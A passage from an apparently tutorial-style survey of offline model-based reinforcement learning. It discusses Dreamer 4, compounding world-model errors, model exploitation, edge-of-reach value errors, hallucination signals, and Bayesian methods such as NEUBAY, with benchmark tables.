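Most of the experiments above use simulated robots described by a few dozen measurements. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses video. Its agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, with no access to the game during training. Its world model has 2 billion parameters and predicts the next video frame from past frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.

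Hafner and colleagues first trained the model to predict the video. They then added a policy that imitates the recorded actions and a network that predicts rewards. Finally, they trained the policy in simulated rollouts that started from recorded situations. In this phase, they used only the sign of each action's *advantage*, the amount by which its simulated return exceeded the expected value. An action with a greatly overestimated return therefore had no more influence than one that was slightly better than expected.

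Dreamer 4 keeps a behaviour prior. Before the last phase, Hafner and colleagues froze a copy of the imitation policy, then penalised the new policy's KL divergence from that copy with a weight of 0.3. The method thus combines simulated practice with the kind of policy constraint used in BRAC. It uses this constraint instead of an uncertainty penalty on the rewards.

Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from offline data alone. An imitation agent based on Gemma 3, a general model of language and images, made the pickaxe in 11%. Some of that gap comes from the world model's better internal representation of the game, because imitation based on that representation already outperformed imitation based on Gemma 3. Comparing Dreamer 4 with its own imitation policy before the last phase gives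 a cleaner measure of the effect of simulated practice. Practice raised the success rate at each milestone compared and shortened the time needed to reach it, with larger gains on harder milestones.

In a separate test, Hafner and colleagues examined whether the model could apply actions learned in one of the game's three worlds to the other two. They trained it on video from all three worlds but supplied the players' actions for only one. In the other two, the model achieved 76% to 80% of the benefit of having every action, according to two measures of image accuracy. When they also left out the video of those two worlds, its predictions were poor, so it could not extrapolate well to scenes missing from its data.

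These results show that practice in a world model can improve on imitation even in a complex visual environment. They provide less evidence about how far a policy can safely move from the recorded behaviour, because none of the agents in the comparison practised in the world model without the prior.

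## Why policies trained in a learned world model fail

Three faults can cause failures like MOPO's on the harder ant-running tasks. The world model's prediction errors can build up over a rollout, the policy can find rewards that exist only in the model, or the critic can assign wrong values to states that rollouts reach only in their last step. Each fault has different signs and needs a different remedy.

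| Fault | What goes wrong | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Each prediction is the input to the next, so errors accumulate | Simulated states drift further from real ones as the rollout gets longer |
| Model exploitation | The policy seeks out actions whose results the model predicts too favourably | Returns in the model rise while real returns fall |
| Edge-of-reach problem | No update ever trains the values of some states at the end of rollouts | Estimated values far exceed anything the simulated rewards could add up to |

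### Errors that compound over a rollout

Suppose that each prediction multiplies the existing error by 1.2 and adds a new error of 0.01. The total error is about 0.07 after 5 steps and about 455 after 50. If existing errors carried over without growing, the total after 50 steps would be 0.5. How fast the total error grows therefore depends on how much the model amplifies earlier errors, as well as on its accuracy over one step.

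Ni and colleagues measured this in models of HalfCheetah, using 200 rollouts that they did not cut short. With an ordinary network, the predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps. With layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features to a fixed overall size, the predicted states stayed within bounds. Their model predicts the change in the state by multiplying $k$ normalised features by a weight matrix $W$. The features have a total length of at most $\sqrt{k}$, so $H$ steps can move the predicted state by at most

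$$H\sqrt{k}\,\|W\|$$

This keeps growth at most linear when it could otherwise explode. A predicted state can still be wrong even when it is well within the bound.

Many methods avoid the problem by keeping rollouts short. According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), long rollouts accumulate the model's errors, but short ones rely more on the critic's estimates, whose errors also accumulate over a long task.

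### Rewards that exist only in the model

If a model of a maze wrongly lets the agent pass through one wall, a policy trained in it will learn the route through that wall, because it is the shortest. This is called model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the phrase to papers from 2018 and 2019, although control researchers wrote about exploiting model uncertainty as early as 1996.

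The same paper gives a formal definition. A model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the wrong order:

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi)$$

The main theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. Every such set contains a pair of policies that the model ranks wrongly, unless the model and the real environment rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

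The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in the model but lowers the real return, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. If no policy has such a change, the two returns always rise and fall together, so they must rank all policies identically. Restricting the policies to near-optimal ones does not avoid the problem, because small changes are still possible among them.

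This theorem counts every reversal, however small, so an exploitable model may still be useful. A second result limits the size of the reversals. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of next states, measured as a total variation distance. The model and the environment cannot disagree about any pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ each, in opposite directions, as long as

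$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the return. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.8, on a scale where returns run from 0 to 10. With the same $\delta$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon$ is about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, which guarantees very little. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0001.

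The bound is tight, so reversals can be this large in the worst case. Shortening the rollouts does not help, because the effective horizon depends only on the discount factor. An offline learner cannot calculate $\delta$ from its dataset, because $\delta$ is the largest error over all state-action pairs, including those absent from the dataset.

### Values that no update ever trains

Sims and colleagues identified a failure that can occur even when the model is perfect. In MOPO and similar methods, rollouts start from recorded states and last $k$ steps. A state is *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it in exactly $k$ steps from a recorded state but no policy can reach it in fewer. When transitions are random, almost any state may have a tiny chance of being reached in fewer steps, so the definition requires only that this chance be negligible.

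For example, suppose a dataset covers positions from 0 to 10 on a track, and one action can move a cart by at most 1. Five-step rollouts can reach position 15, but they can pass 14 only on the fifth step, so the positions beyond 14 are edge-of-reach.

The difficulty comes from how rollouts become training data. A rollout through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k$ provides $k$ transitions, and each update changes the value at a transition's first state using the value at its next state. The final state $s_k$ appears only as a next state, so this rollout never updates its value. This is usually harmless because another rollout reaches the same state at an earlier step, and its value is updated there. But no rollout reaches an edge-of-reach state before the final step, so its value is used to update other values but is never updated itself, like the value of the unrecorded risky action in the two-state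 example.

An error of $e$ in the value at $s_k$ adds $\gamma^{k-t}e$ to the estimate at step $t$. With five-step rollouts and $\gamma = 0.99$, about 95% of the error reaches the estimate for the starting state. The policy then favours actions that lead towards overestimated states, so more rollouts end in them.

A world model thus solves only part of the original problem. The learned policy chooses every action in simulated rollouts, which largely removes the mismatch between the actions in the data and those in the critic's targets. But cutting the rollouts short leaves some states without any actions.

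Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in a simple environment where each action is added to the agent's position on a plane and rollouts start inside a small square. They gave the agent the true dynamics but limited its rollouts to 10 steps instead of the full episode length of 30. Its returns improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to move towards places it had not visited, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. From then on, the estimated values grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the rewards.

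They then repeated the training with the correct values supplied at edge-of-reach states. This corrected the values of only 0.4% of the states that came up during training, yet the agent learned successfully.

### Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

If model errors were the only obstacle, a perfect model should give the best results. Sims and colleagues therefore replaced the learned models used on D4RL with the simulator's true dynamics and kept everything else the same, including the short rollouts. They compared MOBILE, which uses an uncertainty penalty, with their own method, Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL).

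RAVL trains an ensemble of critics and uses the lowest estimate in each target:

$$r + \gamma \min_i Q_i\big(s', \pi(s')\big)$$

The critics' value estimates differ most at edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the estimates most there. RAVL used ten critics on most datasets, with an extra term to keep them from becoming too similar. The table shows average normalised scores.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
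|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

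When the true dynamics replace the learned model, there is no model uncertainty, so the penalties in MOBILE, MOPO and MOReL become zero and all three methods reduce to the same unpenalised procedure. Model errors cannot have caused the collapse in this test, so the missing penalty must have been preventing some other failure.

The comparison has two caveats. Scores on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets hardly changed, so short rollouts do not always cause a collapse. Sims and colleagues also retuned RAVL's diversity term for the true dynamics. The other methods had no equivalent setting to retune, because their penalty was zero and changing its weight would have had no effect.

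Measurements with a learned model support the same explanation. Without a penalty, estimated values on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset rose above $10^{10}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, values that high would require predicted rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but the model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards. On two other datasets, the predicted rewards were slightly lower than the true ones. Model exploitation therefore cannot explain these high values.

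Ni and colleagues later found a similar pattern with a different algorithm, which used no penalty and ended each rollout when the ensemble's disagreement passed a threshold. When they lowered the threshold from the highest disagreement in the dataset to its 90th percentile, rollouts became shorter and the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5. The critics' estimates were far above the actual returns, and Ni and colleagues treat longer rollouts as the remedy.

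### Why uncertainty penalties work on D4RL

Short rollouts may cause most of the trouble on D4RL, yet penalties for model uncertainty still help. Sims and colleagues argue that this is a coincidence. Models tend to be less certain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are also likely to be. A penalty on uncertain transitions therefore discourages the policy from seeking those states, even if the model predicts them perfectly.

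As evidence, they compared MOPO's penalty with the variance among RAVL's critics. The correlation was 0.49 on Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium data. Even the highest of these correlations is modest, with one measure accounting for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The reward measurements and the test with the true dynamics are stronger evidence for the argument.

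A good D4RL score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty detects false predictions. Improving the world model can also make the policy worse, because a more accurate model is less uncertain and the penalty then no longer compensates for the untrained values.

RAVL does not have this weakness, and it lets policies move further from the data than some other pessimistic methods do. EDAC, which has no world model, also takes the minimum over several critics, but it trains them on recorded actions and so penalises unfamiliar ones. RAVL trains its critics on actions that the learned policy takes in simulation, so it can leave an action unpenalised even if it is missing from the dataset. However, RAVL does not address false predictions by the world model. If the model predicts a reward that does not exist and every critic trains on it, the critics can all give similar values that are much too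 high.

Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models of the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, which makes edge-of-reach errors the dominant problem there. In other environments, model errors and edge-of-reach errors may occur together. On an image-based version of D4RL, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results.

### Predicting where a model will hallucinate

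Outside these benchmarks, models that generate video can make predictions that look realistic but depart from what would really happen, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model based on the design of Dreamer 4. Their full collection had 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, and they held back ten to test the model on unseen environments.

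A learned world model can hallucinate in three ways. It may misrepresent the current image, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training. It may ignore the agent's action and generate a plausible future that doesn't depend on it. Or it may generate an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that need no labels or extra training:

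- how much a predicted state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction keeps shifting during the last stages of generation
- how much predictions differ when generation starts from different random noise

They divided each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, the rank correlation between each signal and the model's errors was about 0.80 in absolute value. These sequences came from the 200 training tasks, so the figure does not directly measure how well the signals work in a new environment.

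The errors were concentrated where data were scarce, which suggested two remedies. One was to train further on the existing data, sampling every task equally instead of every frame. This reduced all three warning signals and improved rollout accuracy by 0.88 decibels. Some of that improvement may come from the extra training rather than the change in sampling.

The other remedy was to collect 50 new trajectories for each of the ten unseen tasks. Hansen and Wang then had a planner search the updated model for good action sequences and scored the planner's performance from 0 to 1.

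| New data for the unseen tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to reach likely hallucinations | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources, including trajectories with no actions | 0.390 |

Collecting data where the model was likely to be wrong gave more than half the gain of expert data. Collecting data with random actions gave a lower score than collecting none, so extra coverage did not help unless it was relevant to the task. Each score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences are uncertain. An offline learner could predict hallucination using warning signals from the model alone, but it could not collect the new data needed to prevent hallucination in new environments.

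### New combinations of familiar states and actions

A world model can also fail when nothing in the scene is new. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on four tasks and tested them on eight variants with different goals. They checked that the positions, angles and actions in each variant were individually within the training range, so only their combinations were unusual.

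In one training task, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In the variant Avoid-T, it only has to move around without touching the block. The table below gives the percentage of attempts in which a planner using each model reached its goal. The last column is for a model that receives exact positions and angles instead of images.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Model given exact state |
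|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Insert-Peg (training task) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 92.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |

The model with exact information did well when the agent could move freely, as in Avoid-T and Avoid-Peg, but did worse than on the training tasks when success depended on contact with an object, as in Stack-T and Extract-Peg. Poor vision can therefore explain why some models failed on Avoid-T, but not all of the difficulty with contact.

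Nam and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is a shortcut in the training data. In recordings of Push-T, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model can then predict the next state well without using the action at all:

$$\hat T(s'\mid s,a) \approx \int T(s'\mid s,a')\,\pi_b(a'\mid s)\,da'$$

The right-hand side averages over the actions the behaviour policy would take, so it does not depend on the action $a$ that the planner is considering. To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues replaced recorded actions with nine alternatives and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. It changed less in situations where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because a prediction can be correct even when the model has low sensitivity to the action.

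The shortcut would be a serious obstacle for offline RL. Improving on the behaviour policy means comparing its usual action with other actions in the same state, and a model that ignores the action will predict the same result for all of them. An ensemble may not reveal the mistake, because every network can learn the same shortcut.

Nam and colleagues also describe when new combinations of states and actions are safe. Each part of the next state must depend on only a few variables, the model must have learned that dependence correctly, and the data must cover the relevant combinations of those variables. No part of the model then has to extrapolate, even if the full combination is new. Contact makes these conditions harder to meet because an action's effect changes when the agent touches an object.

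### Repairing a model with human judgements

When new trajectories are too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to recognise a world model's false predictions. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing the model by asking people which of two imagined transitions looks more realistic. The question has to be about realism because someone judging success might prefer an agent that passes through a wall to reach the goal sooner, which would reinforce the model's error.

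If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the log-probability that the model gives to a transition $\sigma$, the method treats the chance that a person prefers $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ as

$$P(\sigma_0 \succ \sigma_1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\ell(\sigma_1)-\ell(\sigma_0)\big)}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences likely, which raises the probability of realistic transitions relative to false ones. Each preference carries little information. In small grid-based puzzles, a model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match the accuracy it could get from 1,000 real transitions.

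RENEW therefore starts from an already trained model and collects preferences mostly about states where an ensemble's predictions differ. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested it on mazes of four sizes with 1,600 preferences. Before the repair, the models predicted 83.8–87.9% of transitions correctly. Preferences about random states raised this to 89.7–93.2%, and RENEW raised it to 94.4–97.2%. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 preferences about random states made the model less accurate, while the same number chosen by RENEW improved it.

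In these experiments, a program that knew the true next state supplied the preferences instead of people, so the results do not show how well the method works when people make mistakes. The experiments also measured the model's accuracy, not the returns of a policy trained in it. RENEW collects few preferences where the networks in the ensemble agree, so it could miss false predictions that they all share.

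## Dropping the penalty: Bayesian world models with long rollouts

RENEW uses disagreement within an ensemble to decide where people should check a model, while most of the pessimistic methods use it to decide where a policy should not go. A Bayesian learner treats the disagreeing models as rival hypotheses about the environment and trains a policy that can infer which one is right during deployment. After training, the policy's weights stay fixed and only its memory of the current episode changes, so this still counts as offline RL.

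### The worst case and the average

Many environments can fit a dataset equally well, because they differ only where it has no records. Ni and colleagues contrast two ways of choosing a policy in this situation:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}_D} J(\pi,m) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim P_D}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi,m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in model $m$, $\mathcal{M}_D$ is the set of models that fit the data, and $P_D$ is the *posterior*, a probability distribution over those models given the data. The expression on the left maximises the worst-case return and the one on the right maximises the average return.

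Much of the pessimism in earlier methods amounts to the worst-case objective. For example, Ni and colleagues proved that taking the Bellman maximum only over recorded actions, as batch-constrained Q-learning does, is equivalent to assuming that every unrecorded action gives the lowest possible reward immediately and at every later step.

Suppose a player has 100 pulls on two slot machines. One is known to pay 0.5 on every pull. The other is untested and is equally likely to pay 0.1 on every pull or 0.9 on every pull.

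| Policy | Total if the untested machine pays 0.1 | Total if it pays 0.9 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull the known machine | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always pull the untested machine | 10 | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Try the untested machine once, then use the better one | 49.6 | 90 | 69.8 | 49.6 |

The worst-case objective favours the known machine because trying the other one could lose 0.4, while the average objective favours the trial because it could gain 40. A policy benefits from the trial on average only if it remembers the result of the first pull. Every policy without memory averages exactly 50 here, even if it mixes the two machines at random.

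### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, worked out what this means for longer tasks. In their setup, each episode begins with a random draw of an environment from the posterior, and the agent has to act without knowing which one was drawn. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem with hidden information. They call it an *epistemic POMDP* because the hidden information is the identity of the environment, which the data failed to settle. The state of the real environment may still be fully visible. The average return in this POMDP equals the Bayesian objective, so the same policy is best for both.

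That policy does not need the whole history of the episode. Ghosh and colleagues proved that the current state and a *belief*, a set of weights on the candidate models, are enough. After each transition, the belief changes by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(m) \;\propto\; b(m)\,p_m(r,s'\mid s,a)$$

If two models start with equal weight and one gives the observed result a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.2, the first model's weight rises to 75%. After three such results it is 96%.

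Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a room with four doors, only one of them unlocked, and a picture that indicates which. A policy trained on a limited set of pictures will sometimes pick the wrong door when shown a new one. If it is deterministic and has no memory, it then tries the same locked door for the rest of the episode, because the state hasn't changed. A pessimistic policy of this kind also gets stuck, while an adaptive policy tries another door. They also proved that in some problems even the best memoryless policy does far worse than the best adaptive one.

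Their algorithm, APE-V, uses an ensemble of critics instead of world models, and shifts its belief towards the critics whose predictions have matched the episode so far. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a conservative version. With 200 training mazes, the figures were 31% and 23%. Its gains on D4RL were small, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is because the D4RL datasets rarely leave several distinct hypotheses to choose between. The D4RL experiments also did not test removing pessimism, because they used a pessimistic method to train APE-V's critics.

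### A bandit with one unrecorded arm

Ni and colleagues removed the penalty, starting with the bandit on which they had measured ensemble disagreement. The dataset records only one arm, which pays out half the time. They trained policies with and without a penalty on disagreement, then tested them on bandits where the unrecorded arm paid out 1%, 30%, 55%, 70% or 99% of the time. Each test episode had 100 pulls.

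With a large enough penalty, the policy always pulls the recorded arm and collects about 50, whatever the other arm is worth. The policy without a penalty briefly tried the unrecorded arm and then settled on the arm that seemed better. It did clearly better than the penalised policy when the unrecorded arm was better, and slightly worse when it was not.

A five-pull trial loses about 2.5 if the new arm pays out 1% of the time, whereas using the new arm throughout gains 49 if it pays out 99% of the time. At 55% there is little to gain, because even 100 pulls measure a payout rate only to within about 5 percentage points.

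The bandit is a favourable case for two reasons. First, a bad pull loses one reward and leaves every later choice open, whereas the risky action in the two-state example gave −10 and ended the episode, so the agent could not have used what it learned. Second, the ensemble's predictions for the unrecorded arm happened to fall on both sides of 0.5. With no data on that arm, the posterior is just the prior, which here comes from the networks' design and random starting weights. If all the predictions had been well below 0.5, the policy would have had no reason to try the arm.

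Ni and colleagues also proved that the average objective can have a theoretical advantage. For each model $m$, let $f(m)$ be its mean squared error along a policy's path and $g(m)$ its mean squared error on the dataset. Worst-case guarantees depend on the largest ratio $f(m)/g(m)$ among plausible models, while the Bayesian guarantee depends on the ratio of average $f$ to average $g$, which is never larger.

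Suppose one model has a posterior probability of 0.9, with $f = 0.02$ and $g = 0.01$. Another has a probability of 0.1 and fits the dataset perfectly, so $g = 0$, but it is wrong elsewhere, with $f = 0.5$. The worst-case ratio is infinite, while the Bayesian ratio is $0.068/0.009 \approx 7.6$. Ni and colleagues used this difference to construct a bandit where the Bayesian policy can beat the worst-case policy by a provable margin. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and it assumes that the posterior includes the true environment.

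### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, overestimated values again become a problem, especially at the edge-of-reach states where short rollouts end. The remedy of Ni and colleagues follows from writing out the critic's target over a rollout of $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\,\hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^H\,Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H})$$

The sum contains rewards predicted by the world model. The last term is the critic's estimate of the return after the rollout, where $\hat h$ is the history so far. As with edge-of-reach states, the factor $\gamma^H$ shrinks any error in that estimate. In practice the critic learns from one-step updates, but applying them at every step of the rollout passes the values back in the same way.

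The following table assumes $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that overestimates the final value by 100, and a model that overestimates every reward by 0.1.

| Rollout length | Error from the critic | Error from predicted rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1 | 0.5 | 95.6 |
| 64 | 52.6 | 4.7 | 57.3 |
| 256 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 16.9 |
| 512 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 10.5 |

Long rollouts thus reduce reliance on the critic and increase reliance on the model. This helps if the model's reward errors stay small. If they grow along the rollout, the values in the third column can become much larger than they are here, and a policy can still exploit a false reward at any rollout length.

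### How NEUBAY works

The full algorithm is called NEUBAY, for "neutral Bayesian". It proceeds in these steps:

1. Train 128 networks on the recorded transitions, keep the 100 that predict held-out data best, and leave them unchanged from then on.
2. Take a recorded episode, cut it at a random point, and give the policy the history up to there.
3. Pick one of the 100 networks and use it for the whole rollout.
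4. Continue until the episode would normally end, or until the ensemble's disagreement exceeds the highest level found anywhere in the dataset.
5. Train the policy and the critic, both of which have memory, on the recorded history and the simulated continuation.

MOPO picks a new network at every step, so its rollouts do not come from any single candidate environment, and a policy could not learn to identify one. Keeping the same network for the whole rollout makes each rollout an episode of the epistemic POMDP.

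Stopping a rollout also differs from entering MOReL's HALT state, because there is no penalty and the critic estimates the return that would have followed. Layer normalisation makes rollouts of hundreds of steps usable. In 21 of 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

NEUBAY has no explicit pessimism, but several features still keep its training near the data, most importantly the stopping rule. Ni and colleagues did not use this rule in the bandit, where it would have ended every rollout at the first pull of the unrecorded arm because the ensemble disagreed so much about it. The bandit therefore shows what a policy can gain by practising freely with an unfamiliar action. In the benchmark version, the policy practises mostly where the ensemble agrees about as well as it does on recorded data, which can include unrecorded actions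 but not highly uncertain ones.

The training loss also gives recorded transitions a large weight: 50% or 80% on all but one of the locomotion datasets and 95% on AntMaze, compared with 5% in MOPO. Ni and colleagues describe a large weight as a softened form of regularisation. Each critic target uses the lower of two estimates drawn from an ensemble of ten critics. They class this as a general precaution against overestimation, not as pessimism about missing data, and found that it played a secondary role.

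### Results on 33 datasets

The table compares NEUBAY's average normalised scores with those of the best other method that uses a world model. The Adroit tasks involve a simulated robotic hand.

| Benchmark | Number of datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| D4RL Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
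| D4RL AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

On D4RL locomotion, NEUBAY is level with MOBILE, which scored 80.0, and well ahead of MOPO, which scored 70.3. A method can therefore be competitive there without an uncertainty penalty. NEUBAY is clearly behind on the other benchmarks, including Adroit, where a method without a world model averaged 35.2. On the two largest AntMaze datasets, NEUBAY scored 0.0 and 0.5, while the best rival scored about 60. NEUBAY's scores were obtained after tuning two settings for each dataset in the true environment, which is also common for its rivals.

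NEUBAY had the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, although four of those leads were smaller than two points. Its clearest success was on Walker2d's medium data, where it scored 106.4 and the next-best method scored 95.5.

Ni and colleagues also grouped the datasets by quality and coverage, and counted how often NEUBAY was among the best methods. A method qualified if its mean score was not significantly below the highest. NEUBAY qualified on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. This test is lenient when training runs vary widely, as on Hopper's random data, where the standard deviation was larger than the mean.

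This pattern only partly agrees with the bandit result. The Bayesian policy had an advantage in the bandit, where the dataset contains a single action and so has the narrowest possible coverage, but NEUBAY does worst on the benchmarks when coverage is narrow. Ni and colleagues suggest that current ensembles do not represent the posterior well enough in such cases. In the bandit, each network only has to estimate one payout rate. For a walking robot, at least one network has to predict the results of unrecorded movements nearly correctly, and 100 networks trained on the same narrow data may all fail to do so.

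### Which parts of the method matter

Ni and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. The averages for Adroit and AntMaze leave out datasets where the full method scored about zero. In the penalty rows, $\lambda$ is the reward deducted when disagreement equals its average in the dataset.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
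| Stop at the 99.9th percentile of disagreement | 69.6 | 58.8 | 17.8 | 35.8 |
| Stop at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Stop at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 1.9 | 32.7 |
| 5 networks instead of 100 | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| Light penalty ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Strong penalty ($\lambda = 5$) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

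The stopping threshold has the largest effect on three of the four benchmarks. Even a high threshold can cut rollouts short, because a long rollout has many chances to cross it. If a policy visited states and actions with the same frequencies as in the dataset, and each step were independent, rollouts would last about 10 steps on average with a threshold at the 90th percentile, about 100 at the 99th and about 1,000 at the 99.9th. With the 90th percentile, scores collapsed to 5 or less on 16 datasets.

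Removing memory mattered much less on the locomotion tasks, lowering the D4RL average by 4.3 points and raising the NeoRL average by 2.1. Most of NEUBAY's success at locomotion therefore comes from long rollouts and little from testing hypotheses after deployment, although that was the original argument for the Bayesian approach. In AntMaze, however, the version without memory almost never reached the goal.

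The penalty results are mixed too. Adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper's medium data, from 24.5 to 48.2 on its random data, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on one Adroit dataset, but each of these three datasets needed a different penalty weight. A light penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL locomotion average, while heavy penalties made results significantly worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. With long rollouts, a penalty is often unnecessary, but no single weight, including zero, is best on every dataset. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for low-quality or moderately broad data where testing during use is acceptable, and suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

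The benchmarks may also understate the value of adaptation. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing tests rarely measure whether a policy improves through further interaction. They propose letting a policy keep its memory over several episodes, in environments that may differ from the one that produced the data, and reporting its return in each episode. A policy that tries something unsuccessful in its first episode could then make up the lost return in later ones. They also argue that strong pessimism during training can make useful actions hard to recover later, but accept that some pessimism may still be necessary.

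### Long rollouts and belief updates with a penalty

Long rollouts can also work with an uncertainty penalty. ADM-v2 (2026) keeps one while running its world model for the full length of an episode, up to 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues report that it performs strongly on popular benchmarks and that its longest rollouts help most when the penalty is strong. With a light penalty, very long rollouts can make its results worse. This agrees with NEUBAY's need for a stopping rule, since a policy has more opportunity to exploit accumulated errors when nothing penalises uncertain predictions.

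Belief updates can also be combined with pessimism. In *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) build a tree of possible futures from each decision. They begin with equal belief in every network of an ensemble and update these beliefs by Bayes' rule after each simulated transition. The tree cannot include every action and next state, since both are continuous, so it adds a new branch only after enough visits to the existing ones. A policy network then learns from the search results, which makes the method fast enough to use in real time.

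Chen and colleagues subtract a MOBILE-style penalty from the simulated rewards, because updating a belief can only shift weight between the networks in the ensemble. If all of the networks are wrong about an unfamiliar region, no set of weights makes the prediction right. Their method outperformed earlier ones on twelve D4RL locomotion datasets and three simulated fusion-control tasks. Like the ADM-v2 results, these results support using better planning in offline RL, but not removing the penalty.

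Bayesian methods also need a way to check whether the posterior is good enough to train a policy on. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, address this for teams of agents that each see only part of the situation. They prove an upper bound on how far the policy's return falls short of the best return. The bound rises with the models' prediction error, averaged over the posterior. They add data in stages and stop refining the models once the error on held-out records barely changes. However, these records come from the same dataset, so a stable error does not show that the models are accurate for actions the dataset lacks. The bound accounts for this because it also depends on how well the dataset covers the agents' joint actions.

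## Recombining known parts with a causal graph

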